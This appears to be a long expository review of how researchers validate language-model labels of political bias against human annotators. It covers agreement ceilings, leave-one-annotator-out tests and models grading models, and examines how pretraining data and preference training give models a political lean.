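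Approval also depends on which labels are checked. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a model filtered examples of users asking a chatbot to revise its text, and one person then judged 150 of them without seeing the model's decisions. Of the 100 examples the model had accepted, 93 were valid. But 28 of the 49 it had rejected as borderline were also valid, and kappa between the model and the person was only 0.41 over all 150. The researchers had chosen to lose valid examples to keep bad ones out. A dataset of "biased" articles built this way could get 93% approval and still leave out most of the bias that is hard to spot.

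Wang and colleagues emphasise recall, which reached 0.90 for speculation. But a model that called every post speculation would have a recall of 1, and the six models used the label freely, on 33% to 59% of posts. Kappa between the models' majority vote and the crowdworkers' was only about 0.31 for this category. The crowdworkers also disagreed among themselves, with an average alpha of 0.15, which limits how well any model could match them. Wang and colleagues justify their 1% sample by citing simulations in which 1% is enough if agreement between coders is above 0.7, but agreement between their own coders was far lower.

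### The annotator pool

Imagine an article that divides readers completely. Everyone in group A calls it biased and nobody in group B does. If a share $p$ of the pool belongs to group A, and three annotators drawn at random vote, "biased" wins when two or three of them come from group A:

$$P(\text{biased}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

| Group A's share of the pool | Chance that the label is "biased" |
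|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 70% | 78% |

The article and the readers' opinions are the same in every row, and only recruitment differs. Hiring more annotators from the same pool makes the label depend even more on recruitment. With 101 annotators and a pool that is 60% group A, "biased" would win about 98% of the time, so the label would look almost certain even though 40% of the pool rejects it.

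Real groups are less uniform, but annotators' politics do affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues found that more conservative annotators were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

Wang and colleagues found that annotators further to the right used the label "hate speech" somewhat more often and "speculation" slightly less often. The earlier result came from different texts and a different definition, so the two findings don't conflict. Wang and colleagues' definition of "hate speech" includes false statements that damage someone's reputation, which in an election year could cover many attacks on candidates. Their finding shows that a rule such as "conservatives see less hate speech" won't carry over from one dataset to the next.

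However, their evidence is weaker than it looks. The statistical tests use about 3,000 labelling decisions, but these came from only 34 people, three of them Republicans and one "very conservative". With so few people in a group, one person's labelling habits can look like a party's. If each crowdworker was equally likely to get each post, about three-quarters of the posts had no Republican among their three annotators, and Republicans could have outvoted the others on fewer than 2%.

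Smaller pools of annotators are common. In *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives*, Banik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) had three researchers decide whether headlines and Facebook posts about the Israel–Palestine conflict were biased, and against whom. The three settled their differences in discussion. Their kappa beforehand was 0.65 to 0.68, which is high for such a subject. GPT-5, working without the guidelines, reached only 0.338 against their final labels. It may have missed bias that any careful reader would see, or departed from a reading that these three people shared. Labels from a second panel with different sympathies could show which explanation is right, which more discussion among the same three people could not do.

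Some projects even use a model to vet annotators. *Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset of car adverts, dropped a pilot session and one annotator whose labels agreed poorly with a model's, and replaced their 30 records with the model's labels. The team first read every affected record and found that the annotators had misunderstood the task. Replacing the labels was probably right for car features. On a political task, though, a careful annotator from group B would also score badly against a model that sided with group A. Removing that person would raise agreement with the model but make the pool less representative.

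### Comparing texts instead of placing them

Some of the disagreement arises because people put the centre in different places. Two readers may agree that one article is further left than another but disagree about whether either is "left". *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* studied this problem using *Question Time*, a BBC debate programme. Twenty-two models scored 23,228 arguments from the programme between 0 (left) and 100 (right), or marked them as not political.

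People then checked the models in two ways. In the pointwise check, three crowdworkers looked at each of 1,000 arguments and said whether it was political at all. Alpha was only 0.305. In the pairwise check, crowdworkers saw two arguments and chose the one further left, while others chose the one further right. The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to turn these choices into rankings of 100 arguments. It gives each argument $i$ a position $\theta_i$ such that

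$$P(i \text{ is judged further right than } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

Two arguments with the same position are equally likely to be chosen as further right. When their positions differ by 1, the argument further right has a 73% chance of being chosen. The rankings from the "further left" and "further right" questions agreed with an alpha of 0.889.

The researchers conclude that people are much better at comparing arguments than at judging them one at a time. Psychologists have long found the same, but the gap between 0.305 and 0.889 exaggerates the advantage. The first figure compares individual people, while the second compares two rankings, each built from about 2,800 judgements, which averages out much of the difference between individuals. The questions also differed, since annotators in the pointwise check did not place arguments on a left–right scale.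 On individual pairs, all three annotators agreed only 22% to 28% of the time, compared with 48.5% in the pointwise check. Some of that drop is expected, because the pairwise task allowed a third answer ("equal") and the models had given both arguments similar scores in about a third of the pairs.

The models did fairly well at ranking. Individual models agreed with the human ranking at an alpha of 0.52 to 0.80 over all pairs, and the best reached 0.86 on pairs where both people and models were confident. This is good evidence for using their scores to order arguments, but no evidence for a label such as "centre", because a ranking doesn't show where the left ends and the centre begins. The landlord and the tenants' organiser could agree on the order of a hundred articles about rent control and still argue over which were neutral.

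### When acceptable labels distort a result

Researchers usually want labels so they can answer another question, such as whether positive coverage of a politician makes an article seem right-wing. Labels that look fine one at a time can still lead to the wrong answer. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, tested this on 9,830 AllSides articles that the company's experts had labelled left, centre or right after several rounds of review.

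Chatterjee compared the experts' left–right labels with three sets of machine labels. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini each produced one set from instructions alone ("zero-shot"), and GPT-4o mini produced another after further training on 2,000 labelled examples ("fine-tuned"). Llama also scored how positive or negative each article was towards the people and topics in it. These sentiment scores were the same in every comparison, so only the source of the left–right labels changed.

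To estimate the effect of sentiment on the label, Chatterjee used double machine learning. The method predicts both the sentiment and the label from the topics an article covers. It then measures how far the unpredicted part of the label moves with the unpredicted part of the sentiment. With left coded as 0, centre as 1 and right as 2, the estimates for a rise of one standard deviation in sentiment were:

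| Sentiment towards | Experts | GPT-4o mini, zero-shot | GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | Llama, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | +0.043 | +0.086 | +0.045 | +0.106 |
| Republican Party | +0.037 | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.050 |
| Healthcare | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.031 | −0.042 |
| Barack Obama | −0.038 | −0.049 | −0.038 | −0.057 |
| Hillary Clinton | −0.044 | −0.060 | −0.048 | −0.063 |
| Democratic Party | −0.046 | −0.054 | −0.047 | −0.051 |

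The +0.043 means that warmer coverage of Trump moved the experts' labels to the right by about 4% of the distance between two neighbouring categories. On these six topics, all four sets of labels gave statistically significant effects in the same direction, so a researcher who only wanted to know the direction could have used any of them.

The effect sizes are less trustworthy. For Trump, the zero-shot labels gave an effect 2 to 2.5 times as large as the experts' labels did. On the other five topics, the zero-shot estimates were 10% to 50% larger, and their confidence intervals overlapped with the experts'. Chatterjee's description of the inflation as roughly two- to threefold therefore fits only Trump. The estimates didn't always agree on direction either. Positive sentiment towards the White House moved Llama's labels significantly to the right, while the estimate from the experts' labels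 pointed left and wasn't significant.

Researchers would have had little warning from ordinary accuracy scores that the effect was inflated. Llama matched the experts' labels better than zero-shot GPT-4o mini did (F1 of 0.55 against 0.50), but it inflated the effect more on five of the six topics. Once researchers notice that such estimates need correcting, they can correct them statistically with a sample of expert labels.

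The experts' smaller effects may not be the true ones. An article's publisher may have influenced how AllSides' experts labeled it, and random inconsistency in their labels would also shrink the estimates. No person checked Llama's sentiment scores, which may be correlated with its political labels. That could inflate the effects estimated from Llama's labels, but it wouldn't explain why the estimated Trump effect also doubled with GPT-4o mini's labels.

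The conference proceedings version of the study, which used 1,265 articles, reached a different conclusion about fine-tuning. Chatterjee combined topics into groups and found no significant effects with the experts' labels, but several with the fine-tuned model's. Chatterjee suggested that fine-tuning had taught the model to use sentiment as a shortcut for judging ideology. In the larger analysis, fine-tuning brought the effects close to the experts'. The larger analysis deserves more weight, since some groups in the smaller one had as few as 21 articles and Chatterjee had warned that it might miss real effects. A researcher who had only the smaller study would have avoided the model that turned out to be the best substitute for the experts.

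### When models check models

Suppose a model tends to apply the label "left" to any article that quotes a tenants' group, and a researcher uses its labels to test a newer model from the same company. The newer model learned from much of the same text and has the same tendency. The test will count their shared mistakes as correct answers and penalize a model that labels those articles correctly. The score then partly measures how closely a model resembles the one that made the labels.

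Human approval doesn't reliably remove this circularity. In *Fact or Fiction?*, Chatrath, Lotif and Raza (2024) had five open models label news articles as factually correct or incorrect. People reviewed the models' majority vote, and the researchers called the result "gold data". They then graded the same five models against it and reported accuracies of 74.5% to 89.3%. If the reviewers were anchored as Schroeder's annotators were, those figures are too high.

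Chatrath and colleagues also used two other models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, to judge the labels. They chose two so that no labeller would be judged only by a member of its own family. The Llama judge agreed with the two Llama labellers 2 to 3 points more often than GPT-4o mini did. It agreed with the other three labellers about as often as GPT-4o mini did, or less often. This pattern is consistent with the Llama judge favouring its own family, but on 500 articles such small differences could be chance.

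Using a model from another company helps less than one might expect. In several of these studies, models agreed with one another more than they agreed with people:

| Study and task | Measure | Model with model | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues: themes in conversations | F1 | 0.62 | 0.44–0.47 |
| *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*: political or not, confident items | alpha | 0.578 | 0.424 (median) |
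| Wang and colleagues: speculation | kappa | 0.58 (mean) | 0.26–0.37 |
| Chen and colleagues: left, neutral or right | kappa | 0.68 and 0.82 | 0.70–0.73 |

The table shows that a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a label is right. Chen's study is a partial exception, since Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with GPT-4 slightly less than the human annotators did. The table doesn't prove that the models share mistakes, because human inconsistency alone would lower the last column.

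The problem is harder to solve when the same model writes and labels the texts. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 write left-leaning and right-leaning answers and later classify them. On gender and sexuality, it classified 98% of its left-leaning answers as left but only 43% of its right-leaning answers as right, and labelled most of the rest neutral. Its labels alone can't show whether it wrote milder answers for the right or applied a different standard of neutrality to each side.

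### Would annotators have approved the other label?

Six of ten annotators chose "centre" for the rent-control article and four chose "left". If ten similar people were shown "centre" and asked whether it is acceptable, nine might say yes, including several who would have chosen "left" but can see the case for "centre". If another ten were shown "left", seven might accept it. Both groups could be answering honestly, but a researcher who ran only the first check would report 90% approval for "centre" without learning that "left" would get 70%.

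*ReasoningFlow* (2026), a study of models' written reasoning, aptly calls checks of this kind "acceptability judgments". One person edited the machine's labels instead of starting from scratch, and the researchers expect that agreement would have been lower otherwise. Approval shows that a particular group of annotators found the label they were shown acceptable, but they might also have accepted a different one.

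Researchers can test how much an approval shows by giving a random half of the annotators the machine's label and the other half a rival label. If most of the first group accept the machine's label and most of the second group reject the rival, the machine's label is sound enough to use for testing models. If most of both groups accept the label they were shown, the article has two acceptable labels, and a model that gives the rival label hasn't made a mistake.

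## How closely can a model match people who disagree with one another?

When annotators disagree about an article, a model that gives it a single label must disagree with some of them. A perfect score is then impossible, so a model's score is meaningful only when compared with the highest score possible.

### The agreement ceiling

Suppose a test compares the model's label for each item with the label of one annotator chosen at random. There are two possible labels, and on item $i$ a share $p_i$ of the annotators, at least half, chose the more popular one. A model that gives the popular label matches the random annotator with probability $p_i$. If it gives the other label, the probability is $1 - p_i$, which is never larger. The best possible score over $N$ items is therefore the average of $p_i$:

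$$\text{agreement ceiling} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

Suppose three annotators label each of 100 articles, and they are unanimous on 60 and split two to one on the other 40. A model that gives each article one label can match at most (60 × 1 + 40 × 2/3) / 100, or about 87%, of the annotators' labels. A model that scores 80% is therefore about 7 points below the highest possible score, though it is 20 points below 100%.

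It helps to see what else would produce scores in this range:

| Labels on the 60 clear articles | Labels on the 40 disputed articles | Agreement with a random annotator |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | Always the majority's | 87% |
| All correct | Chosen by tossing a coin | 80% |
| All correct | Always the lone dissenter's | 73% |
| Another annotator's | Another annotator's | 73% |

The model that scored 80% might label every clear article correctly and guess at the disputed ones. It might instead match the majority label on every disputed article and mislabel about seven articles that no annotator found difficult, which would be more worrying. Separate scores for clear and disputed articles would distinguish these two cases.

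The bottom two rows matter more for politics. A model that sides with the lone dissenter in every dispute matches people exactly as often as they match one another. If the dissenters mostly lean the same way politically, the model's labels will lean that way too, but its agreement score will still look like a person's.

The ceiling also depends on what the test compares the model with. A model can match the majority label 100% of the time, even though the average annotator matches it 87% of the time. In *AltRA-Test*, a study of when models can stand in for annotators, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can tell whether a model's score is good without knowing how people would score.

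With few annotators, the estimated ceiling is too high. If the public is evenly divided over an article, no label can match more than half of the public. But three annotators will be unanimous a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the estimate will average 75% when the true ceiling is 50%. On the most contested articles, a model can therefore fall well short of the estimated ceiling even though no model could have done better.

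### Do models and people disagree about the same texts?

If the ceiling explains why models fall short of 100%, models should differ from people mainly on texts that people also disagree about. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on their fourteen political science tasks. Each task was a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it attacks an opponent or presents climate change as a security threat. Thirteen models, released between May 2024 and April 2026, and three people labelled 100 texts for each task using the same codebooks. The three people didn't discuss hard cases or look anything up, because that would have given them information the models lacked.

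Nakamura and colleagues divided the studies into seven with higher human agreement (an alpha above 0.4) and seven with lower:

| | More reliable studies | Less reliable studies |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and people, leaving out Mistral 7B | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Raw agreement with a held-out coder when the other two agree | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Raw agreement with a held-out coder when the other two disagree | 0.66 | 0.65 |
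| Spread of the models' answers when people are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Spread of the models' answers when people are split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

All the models except Mistral 7B, the oldest, agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, and both kinds of agreement were lower on the same tasks.

For the middle rows, the researchers set aside one coder's labels, sorted the texts by whether the other two coders agreed, and compared each model with the coder they had set aside. They repeated this for all three coders. In the more reliable studies, agreement with the set-aside coder was about 0.89 on texts where the other two agreed and 0.66 where they disagreed. With three coders and two possible labels, the set-aside coder always forms a majority with one of the other two when those two disagree. So 0.66 is also the rate at which the models sided with the majority on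 these texts, which is better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

The bottom rows use Gini impurity, the probability that two randomly drawn model answers differ. It equals $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of the thirteen models that answered "yes", and it roughly tripled on texts that split the human coders.

The researchers also assigned each of 165 American crowdworkers one task and 20 texts. The models had agreed most on half of these texts and least on the other half. Similarly, the crowdworkers disagreed with one another more on texts that divided the models or the three coders. But they agreed with the coders less than the models did.

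In a further experiment, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one codebook, used to decide whether advisers' statements during Cold War crises discussed an adversary's domestic politics. With clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, agreement between the three coders (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the coders, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small older models did worse with the longer instructions.

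Nakamura and colleagues conclude that when a capable model and a careful person disagree, researchers shouldn't presume that the person is right. They propose using disagreement among models to find the texts that need human attention, and using statistical bounds for texts that stay ambiguous. They cite a 2026 working paper by the political scientists Bisbee and Spirling, *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*, one of a growing number of works that question treating human labels as free of error.

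### Can a model agree with people and still be biased?

The experiments are good evidence that vague rules and ambiguous texts cause much of the disagreement. They don't show that the models are unbiased, because a model can disagree with people on exactly the texts people disagree about and still favor the same side every time.

Suppose three annotators label 100 articles as "left" or "centre". They all agree on 70, labelling 10 "left" and 60 "centre". They split two to one on the other 30, with a majority choosing "left" for 15 and "centre" for 15. A model matches the annotators on the 70 articles they agree on and labels all 30 disputed articles "left".

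| | An annotator | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with another annotator | 80% (average) | 85% |
| Articles labelled "left" | 25 (average) | 40 |

This model disagrees with people only on texts that people also disagree about, and it agrees with people more than they agree with one another. Yet it labels 60% more articles as left-leaning than they do. Counting how often the model's label is to the left or to the right of a person's would reveal this tilt.

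In the published figures for the less reliable studies, two human coders gave different labels to about 25% of texts, while the spread of the models' answers implies that two models differed on only about 15%. Where the codebook left the most room for judgment, the models therefore agreed with each other more than the people did. They may have applied the codebook more consistently, or similar training may have led them to interpret texts in similar ways. None of the fourteen tasks involved judging whether a text leaned left or right, so the study provides little evidence about which explanation would hold for political bias.

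The human side of the comparison also calls for caution. The three coders were the researchers themselves, doctoral students in political science who weren't specialists in all fourteen subjects. They reconstructed the codebooks from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they later tested, and this could have made the wording easier for models to follow. In the codebook experiment, they wrote the new rules and then recoded texts they had already seen. That experience may account for some of their improvement, but it can't explain why the models improved too.

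Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their coders had none of the training, pilot coding or reconciliation that textbooks recommend, so a trained team would probably agree with one another more. They therefore claim only that people and models behave alike when given the same written rules, not that models match trained experts.

In three of the studies, the researchers could compare their labels with the original study's labels for the same concept, and they disagreed with those no more than they disagreed with one another. For two studies, they also recruited five specialists with doctorates. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that were easy for the models, but only 60% of the time on texts the models had disagreed on. Oddly, on those harder texts the specialists agreed more often with the crowdworkers (66%) than with the researchers or the models (56%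 each), though this could be chance because there were only ten such texts per study.

The last check addressed the reconstructed codebooks. The researchers and the models coded 100 texts from each of three further studies, using detailed codebooks written by other scholars. On a task about nostalgia in party politics, the original coders agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.56, and two of the models agreed with them at 0.54 and 0.57. On a dataset of political violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original labels at 0.64 and 0.67, compared with 0.46 for the researchers. The dataset dates from 2015, so the models may have seen it in training.

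Together, the checks suggest that the three researchers were fairly typical coders. But the checks measure only how often labels match, not which way they differ.

### Comparing a model with the annotator it would replace

A researcher can judge a score such as 80% by asking whether a person would have done better. In a leave-one-annotator-out comparison, the researcher sets one annotator aside and checks whether the model's labels or that annotator's labels are closer to those of the rest of the group, then repeats this for every annotator. The result depends heavily on how the researcher counts ties.

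Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, studied how people change their minds in online deliberations. They had GPT-4o label participants' statements as opposing, neutral towards or supporting proposals such as electing the US president by national popular vote. To check the labels, four graduate students labelled 40 of the statements. All four agreed on only 15. The researchers then compared GPT-4o with each held-out student on each statement, which gave 160 comparisons:

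| Closer to the average of the other three students | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 |
| The held-out student | 10 |
| Tie | 114 |

The researchers report that GPT-4o matched or exceeded the held-out student in 94% of comparisons (150 of 160), but 114 of those 150 were ties. GPT-4o was strictly closer to the group in only 22.5% of comparisons, and if ties are counted the same way for the students, they matched or exceeded GPT-4o in 77.5%. A reader who saw only the 94% would imagine a much larger advantage. The researchers' conclusion that GPT-4o tracks the group at least as well as one student still holds, because GPT-4o won 36 of the 46 comparisons that had a winner.

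Their measure of closeness may also favour a cautious model. "Oppose" counts as 0, "neutral" as 1 and "support" as 2, and the target is the average of three students' labels. If one student chose "oppose" and two chose "support", the average is about 1.33, which is closer to "neutral" than to "support", although none of the three chose "neutral".

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the leave-one-out comparison into a formal test. For categories such as left and centre, it works like this:

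1. Set annotator $j$ aside. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as $j$.
2. Give the model a point if its share is at least as high as $j$'s, and give $j$ a point if $j$'s share is at least as high as the model's. In a tie, both get a point.
3. Let $\rho^f_j$ be the proportion of items on which the model got a point and $\rho^h_j$ the proportion on which $j$ did. Test statistically whether $\rho^f_j > \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$. The margin $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model being cheaper than a person.
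4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The margin can inflate this result, but ties can't, because they add equally to both sides. Suppose that on 100 articles the model is closer to the group on 10, the annotator is closer on 16, and they tie on 74. Then $\rho^f_j$ is 0.84 and $\rho^h_j$ is 0.90. Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, who are expensive, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With a margin of 0.2, the model easily beats this annotator. With the same labels and a margin of 0.1, it doesn't, because the difference isn't statistically significant. When the researchers varied the margin for four models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset at margins above 0.3, and nearly all failed below 0.05. They ask anyone who uses the test to justify the margin and to report how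 well the annotators agreed.

On nine of their ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with at least one prompting method. Success varied even within a dataset. For example, models that judged the colour of skin lesions well enough to replace a person struggled to judge the lesions' shape.

With two labels and three annotators, the smallest number of annotators that Calderon and colleagues recommend, the test can't count a disputed item against a model. If the held-out annotator belongs to the majority, the other two disagree, so the model and the held-out annotator each match one of them and tie. If the held-out annotator is the dissenter, they match neither of the others, so the model can't do worse. The model that called all 30 disputed articles "left" would therefore pass easily. With four or more annotators, a model can lose on disputed items. Calderon and colleagues say that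 subjective tasks need other methods, and they suggest a version of the test that gives more weight to minority opinions.

Their test also works best when the same people label every item, which is rare in large datasets. Omar and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the earlier test, removed that requirement. They draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's label, and calculate alpha before and after. They repeat this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement ($1 - \alpha$) in at least 95% of the resamples.

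The researchers ran 18 models on up to 20 datasets each. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%), and in 95 (47%) when they used each model's best prompt. The task mattered more than the model. Every model passed at judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed on hate speech or persuasiveness. This is a good reason to run the test on the specific political labeling task and not rely on a model's success on other tasks.

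Omar and colleagues state that their test can't detect errors that a model shares with the annotators. In simulations where a majority and a minority of annotators held different views, a model that followed the majority usually passed. The invented model that always answers "left" in a dispute would also pass. Replacing one annotator with it would raise alpha from about 0.47 to 0.60, because it always gives the same answer where people vary.

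The researchers offer two remedies. The first is a version of the test that also fails a model if it raises agreement too much. This would catch the tilted model, but it would also fail a model that sided with the majority in every dispute. The second is to run the test separately within each group of annotators. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with the whole pool, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. A political dataset could group annotators by the party they support, if enough supporters of each party had labelled every item.

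### How much human disagreement is error?

A disagreement caused by a careless click lowers the agreement ceiling just as much as one between considered views. If 10 of the 40 disputes in the first example came from careless clicks, correcting them would leave 70 unanimous articles and 30 disputed ones, and the ceiling would rise from 87% to 90%. The model at 80% would then be 10 points below the ceiling.

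Xu and colleagues cite *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) as evidence that people disagree systematically even about whether one sentence follows from another. The field had regarded this task, called natural language inference, as objective, and the evidence challenged the old view that disagreement is mostly noise.

Xu and colleagues also rely on *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the analysis of the preference datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In both datasets, several people compare or rate two answers to the same request. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different answers, leaving out pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed, or just over 30% of the two combined.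 Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% and 15% of pairs, respectively.

The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded why people might have disagreed. These were some of the causes:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answers | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of declining a request | 20% | 0% |
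| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The columns don't add up to 100%, because they show only some of the ten causes and one pair can have several. Assigning causes also involves judgement. When three of the researchers classified the same pairs independently, their agreement, measured by kappa, was just under 0.6.

Xu and colleagues presumably took their figure of under a quarter for pure annotation error from the last row of the table, but that row covers mistakes in the models' answers, such as invented facts. Preferring an answer that contains an invented fact is an annotation error only if the annotator overlooked it, rather than noticing it and preferring the answer for other reasons. The table also has no row for misclicks between two sound answers. So the study gives strong evidence that taste and unclear requests lie behind many disputes, but it doesn't measure how often annotators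 make mistakes.

The figure also does not carry over to political labels. People who disagree about how long a recipe should be have different preferences and neither is mistaken, but people who disagree about whether an article is left-leaning may have read it differently, or one of them may have skimmed it. The refusals are the cases in Zhang's samples that come closest to politics. In one, a user asked why Latinos are privileged. One answer said that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologised and rejected the premise. Annotators disagreed about which was better, and carelessness is an unlikely reason.

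To estimate how much of the disagreement in a political dataset is error, a researcher could ask annotators who disagreed with all the others to label the same articles again a few weeks later, mixed in with different ones. Those who had misclicked would mostly change their answers, while those who had read the article differently would mostly repeat them.

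## How does training give a model a political lean?

A model has a political lean if its outputs consistently tilt towards one side over many items. For example, it might label every disputed article "left" or keep giving left-wing answers to policy questions. Nearly all research on the causes is about models that answer questions, and its findings may not apply to models that label texts.

A political lean can come from pretraining, post-training or both. The cleanest test of pretraining's effect would be to pretrain the same model twice on different texts, but that is so expensive that researchers mostly compare finished models with their pretraining data. These comparisons can show that a lean correlates with the data, but not that the data caused it. Post-training costs far less, so experiments on it are more common.

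### The text a model learns from

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) asked whether models' answers resemble public opinion or the text in training corpora. They used 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. Political scientists had surveyed at least 1,500 Americans about each case. In a case about Covid limits on religious gatherings, 77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats sided with the Court. Eight models answered each question 30 times. The researchers then searched five large corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B score how strongly each document supported the ruling. Every model, group of respondents and corpus then had a level of support for each ruling.

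Two versions of OLMo, an open model with published training data, correlated with that data (the Dolma corpus) at 0.57 and 0.63. Most models showed no significant correlation with the survey respondents. Llama 3 70B was an exception, correlating nearly as well with Democrats (0.48) as with the closest public copy of its training data (0.53), and the difference could be due to chance.

The OLMo result is the most informative because only those two models were known to have been trained on the exact corpus used in the comparison. But six of the eight models correlated with Dolma, including GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI has not disclosed. The correlation can't show that a model got its stances from a particular corpus, since large collections of web text may resemble one another. Llama 3 70B also judged the documents and was one of the models tested, so part of the correlation may reflect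 how models interpret political texts.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* measures the corpora on a larger scale. Two language models classified samples of documents from three model families whose pretraining data barely overlap:

| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3, pretraining) | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
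| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3, late pretraining) | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2, pretraining) | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (Pythia, pretraining) | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 |
| Example answers (OLMo 3, post-training) | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| Preference pairs (OLMo 3, post-training) | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

The other documents, about 95%, were neutral and mostly not political. The true imbalance may be larger, because the classifiers found 75% of the right-leaning texts in a test set of news articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

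The researchers also compared stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection, and found an average correlation of 0.88 between models and their training data. However, each correlation is based on only eight points, one per issue. The four pretraining corpora also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model that matches one will match them all. The researchers say their results don't show that changing the data would change the model.

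Comparing training stages helps locate where the lean arises. OLMo 3's stances already correlated with its pretraining data at about 0.9 before any post-training, and they pointed in the same direction at every later stage.

### From base model to chatbot

Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, gave twelve political questionnaires to the pretrained base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and to the version Meta had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They report that the fine-tuned version was 11% more liberal on average.

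Most of that figure comes from one questionnaire, a scale of sexist attitudes on which the two versions differed by 95% of the possible range. Without it, the average difference falls to 3%. The fine-tuned model was more liberal on seven scales, more conservative on four and unchanged on one. The base model's answers are also hard to interpret. It got the most liberal score possible on a general ideology scale and nearly the highest score possible for right-wing authoritarianism. Few people hold both views, but a model that favours one form of answer regardless of the question could easily get both scores. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) points out that base models often fail to answer test questions properly because they continue documents.

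Neuman and colleagues also asked seven chatbots to estimate how much fine-tuning had changed their answers. The estimates averaged 11% as well, but they add little evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model has no record of its own training.

Other comparisons give mixed results. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) scored models on role-play scenarios from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Qwen's base model scored 25.7 and its fine-tuned version 26.1. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) asked models for policy recommendations and found that base models leaned left, though generally less than chatbots.

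Some of the apparent shift may come from fine-tuned models answering more reliably. Suppose a base model answers half of all questions at random and gives left-leaning answers to 70% of the rest. Overall, 60% of its answers will lean left. Fine-tuning that only stopped the random answers would raise that figure to 70% without changing the model's stance on anything.

### How preference labels can shift a stance by accident

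Developers can also shift a model's stance without labelling a single political answer. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that ranked the *Question Time* arguments. If annotators prefer one kind of answer 60% of the time, its reward ends up higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the standard form of post-training, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the reward adjusts the base model's probabilities:

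$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ is the strength of the training.

Suppose annotators compare answers about illness and family quarrels, and 60% of the time they prefer the one that shows more concern for anyone who might suffer. A user later asks the model whether it supports rent control. Its "yes" answers mostly discuss tenants facing eviction and its "no" answers mostly discuss housing supply, so the reward model scores "yes" higher. If the base model was equally likely to say "yes" or "no", training with $\beta = 1$ makes "yes" 60% likely. Training with $\beta = 5$ makes it 88% likely, which turns a mild preference about tone into a firm stance on housing.

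Experiments support parts of this explanation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces reward models' overrating of features such as length and lists to patterns in their training data. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary reward models on labels with a deliberate gender bias, and the models reproduced most of it. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on factually defensible questions and answers about economics that leaned left or right. The model's answers shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. Datasets about workplace policy and personal finance had similar effects.

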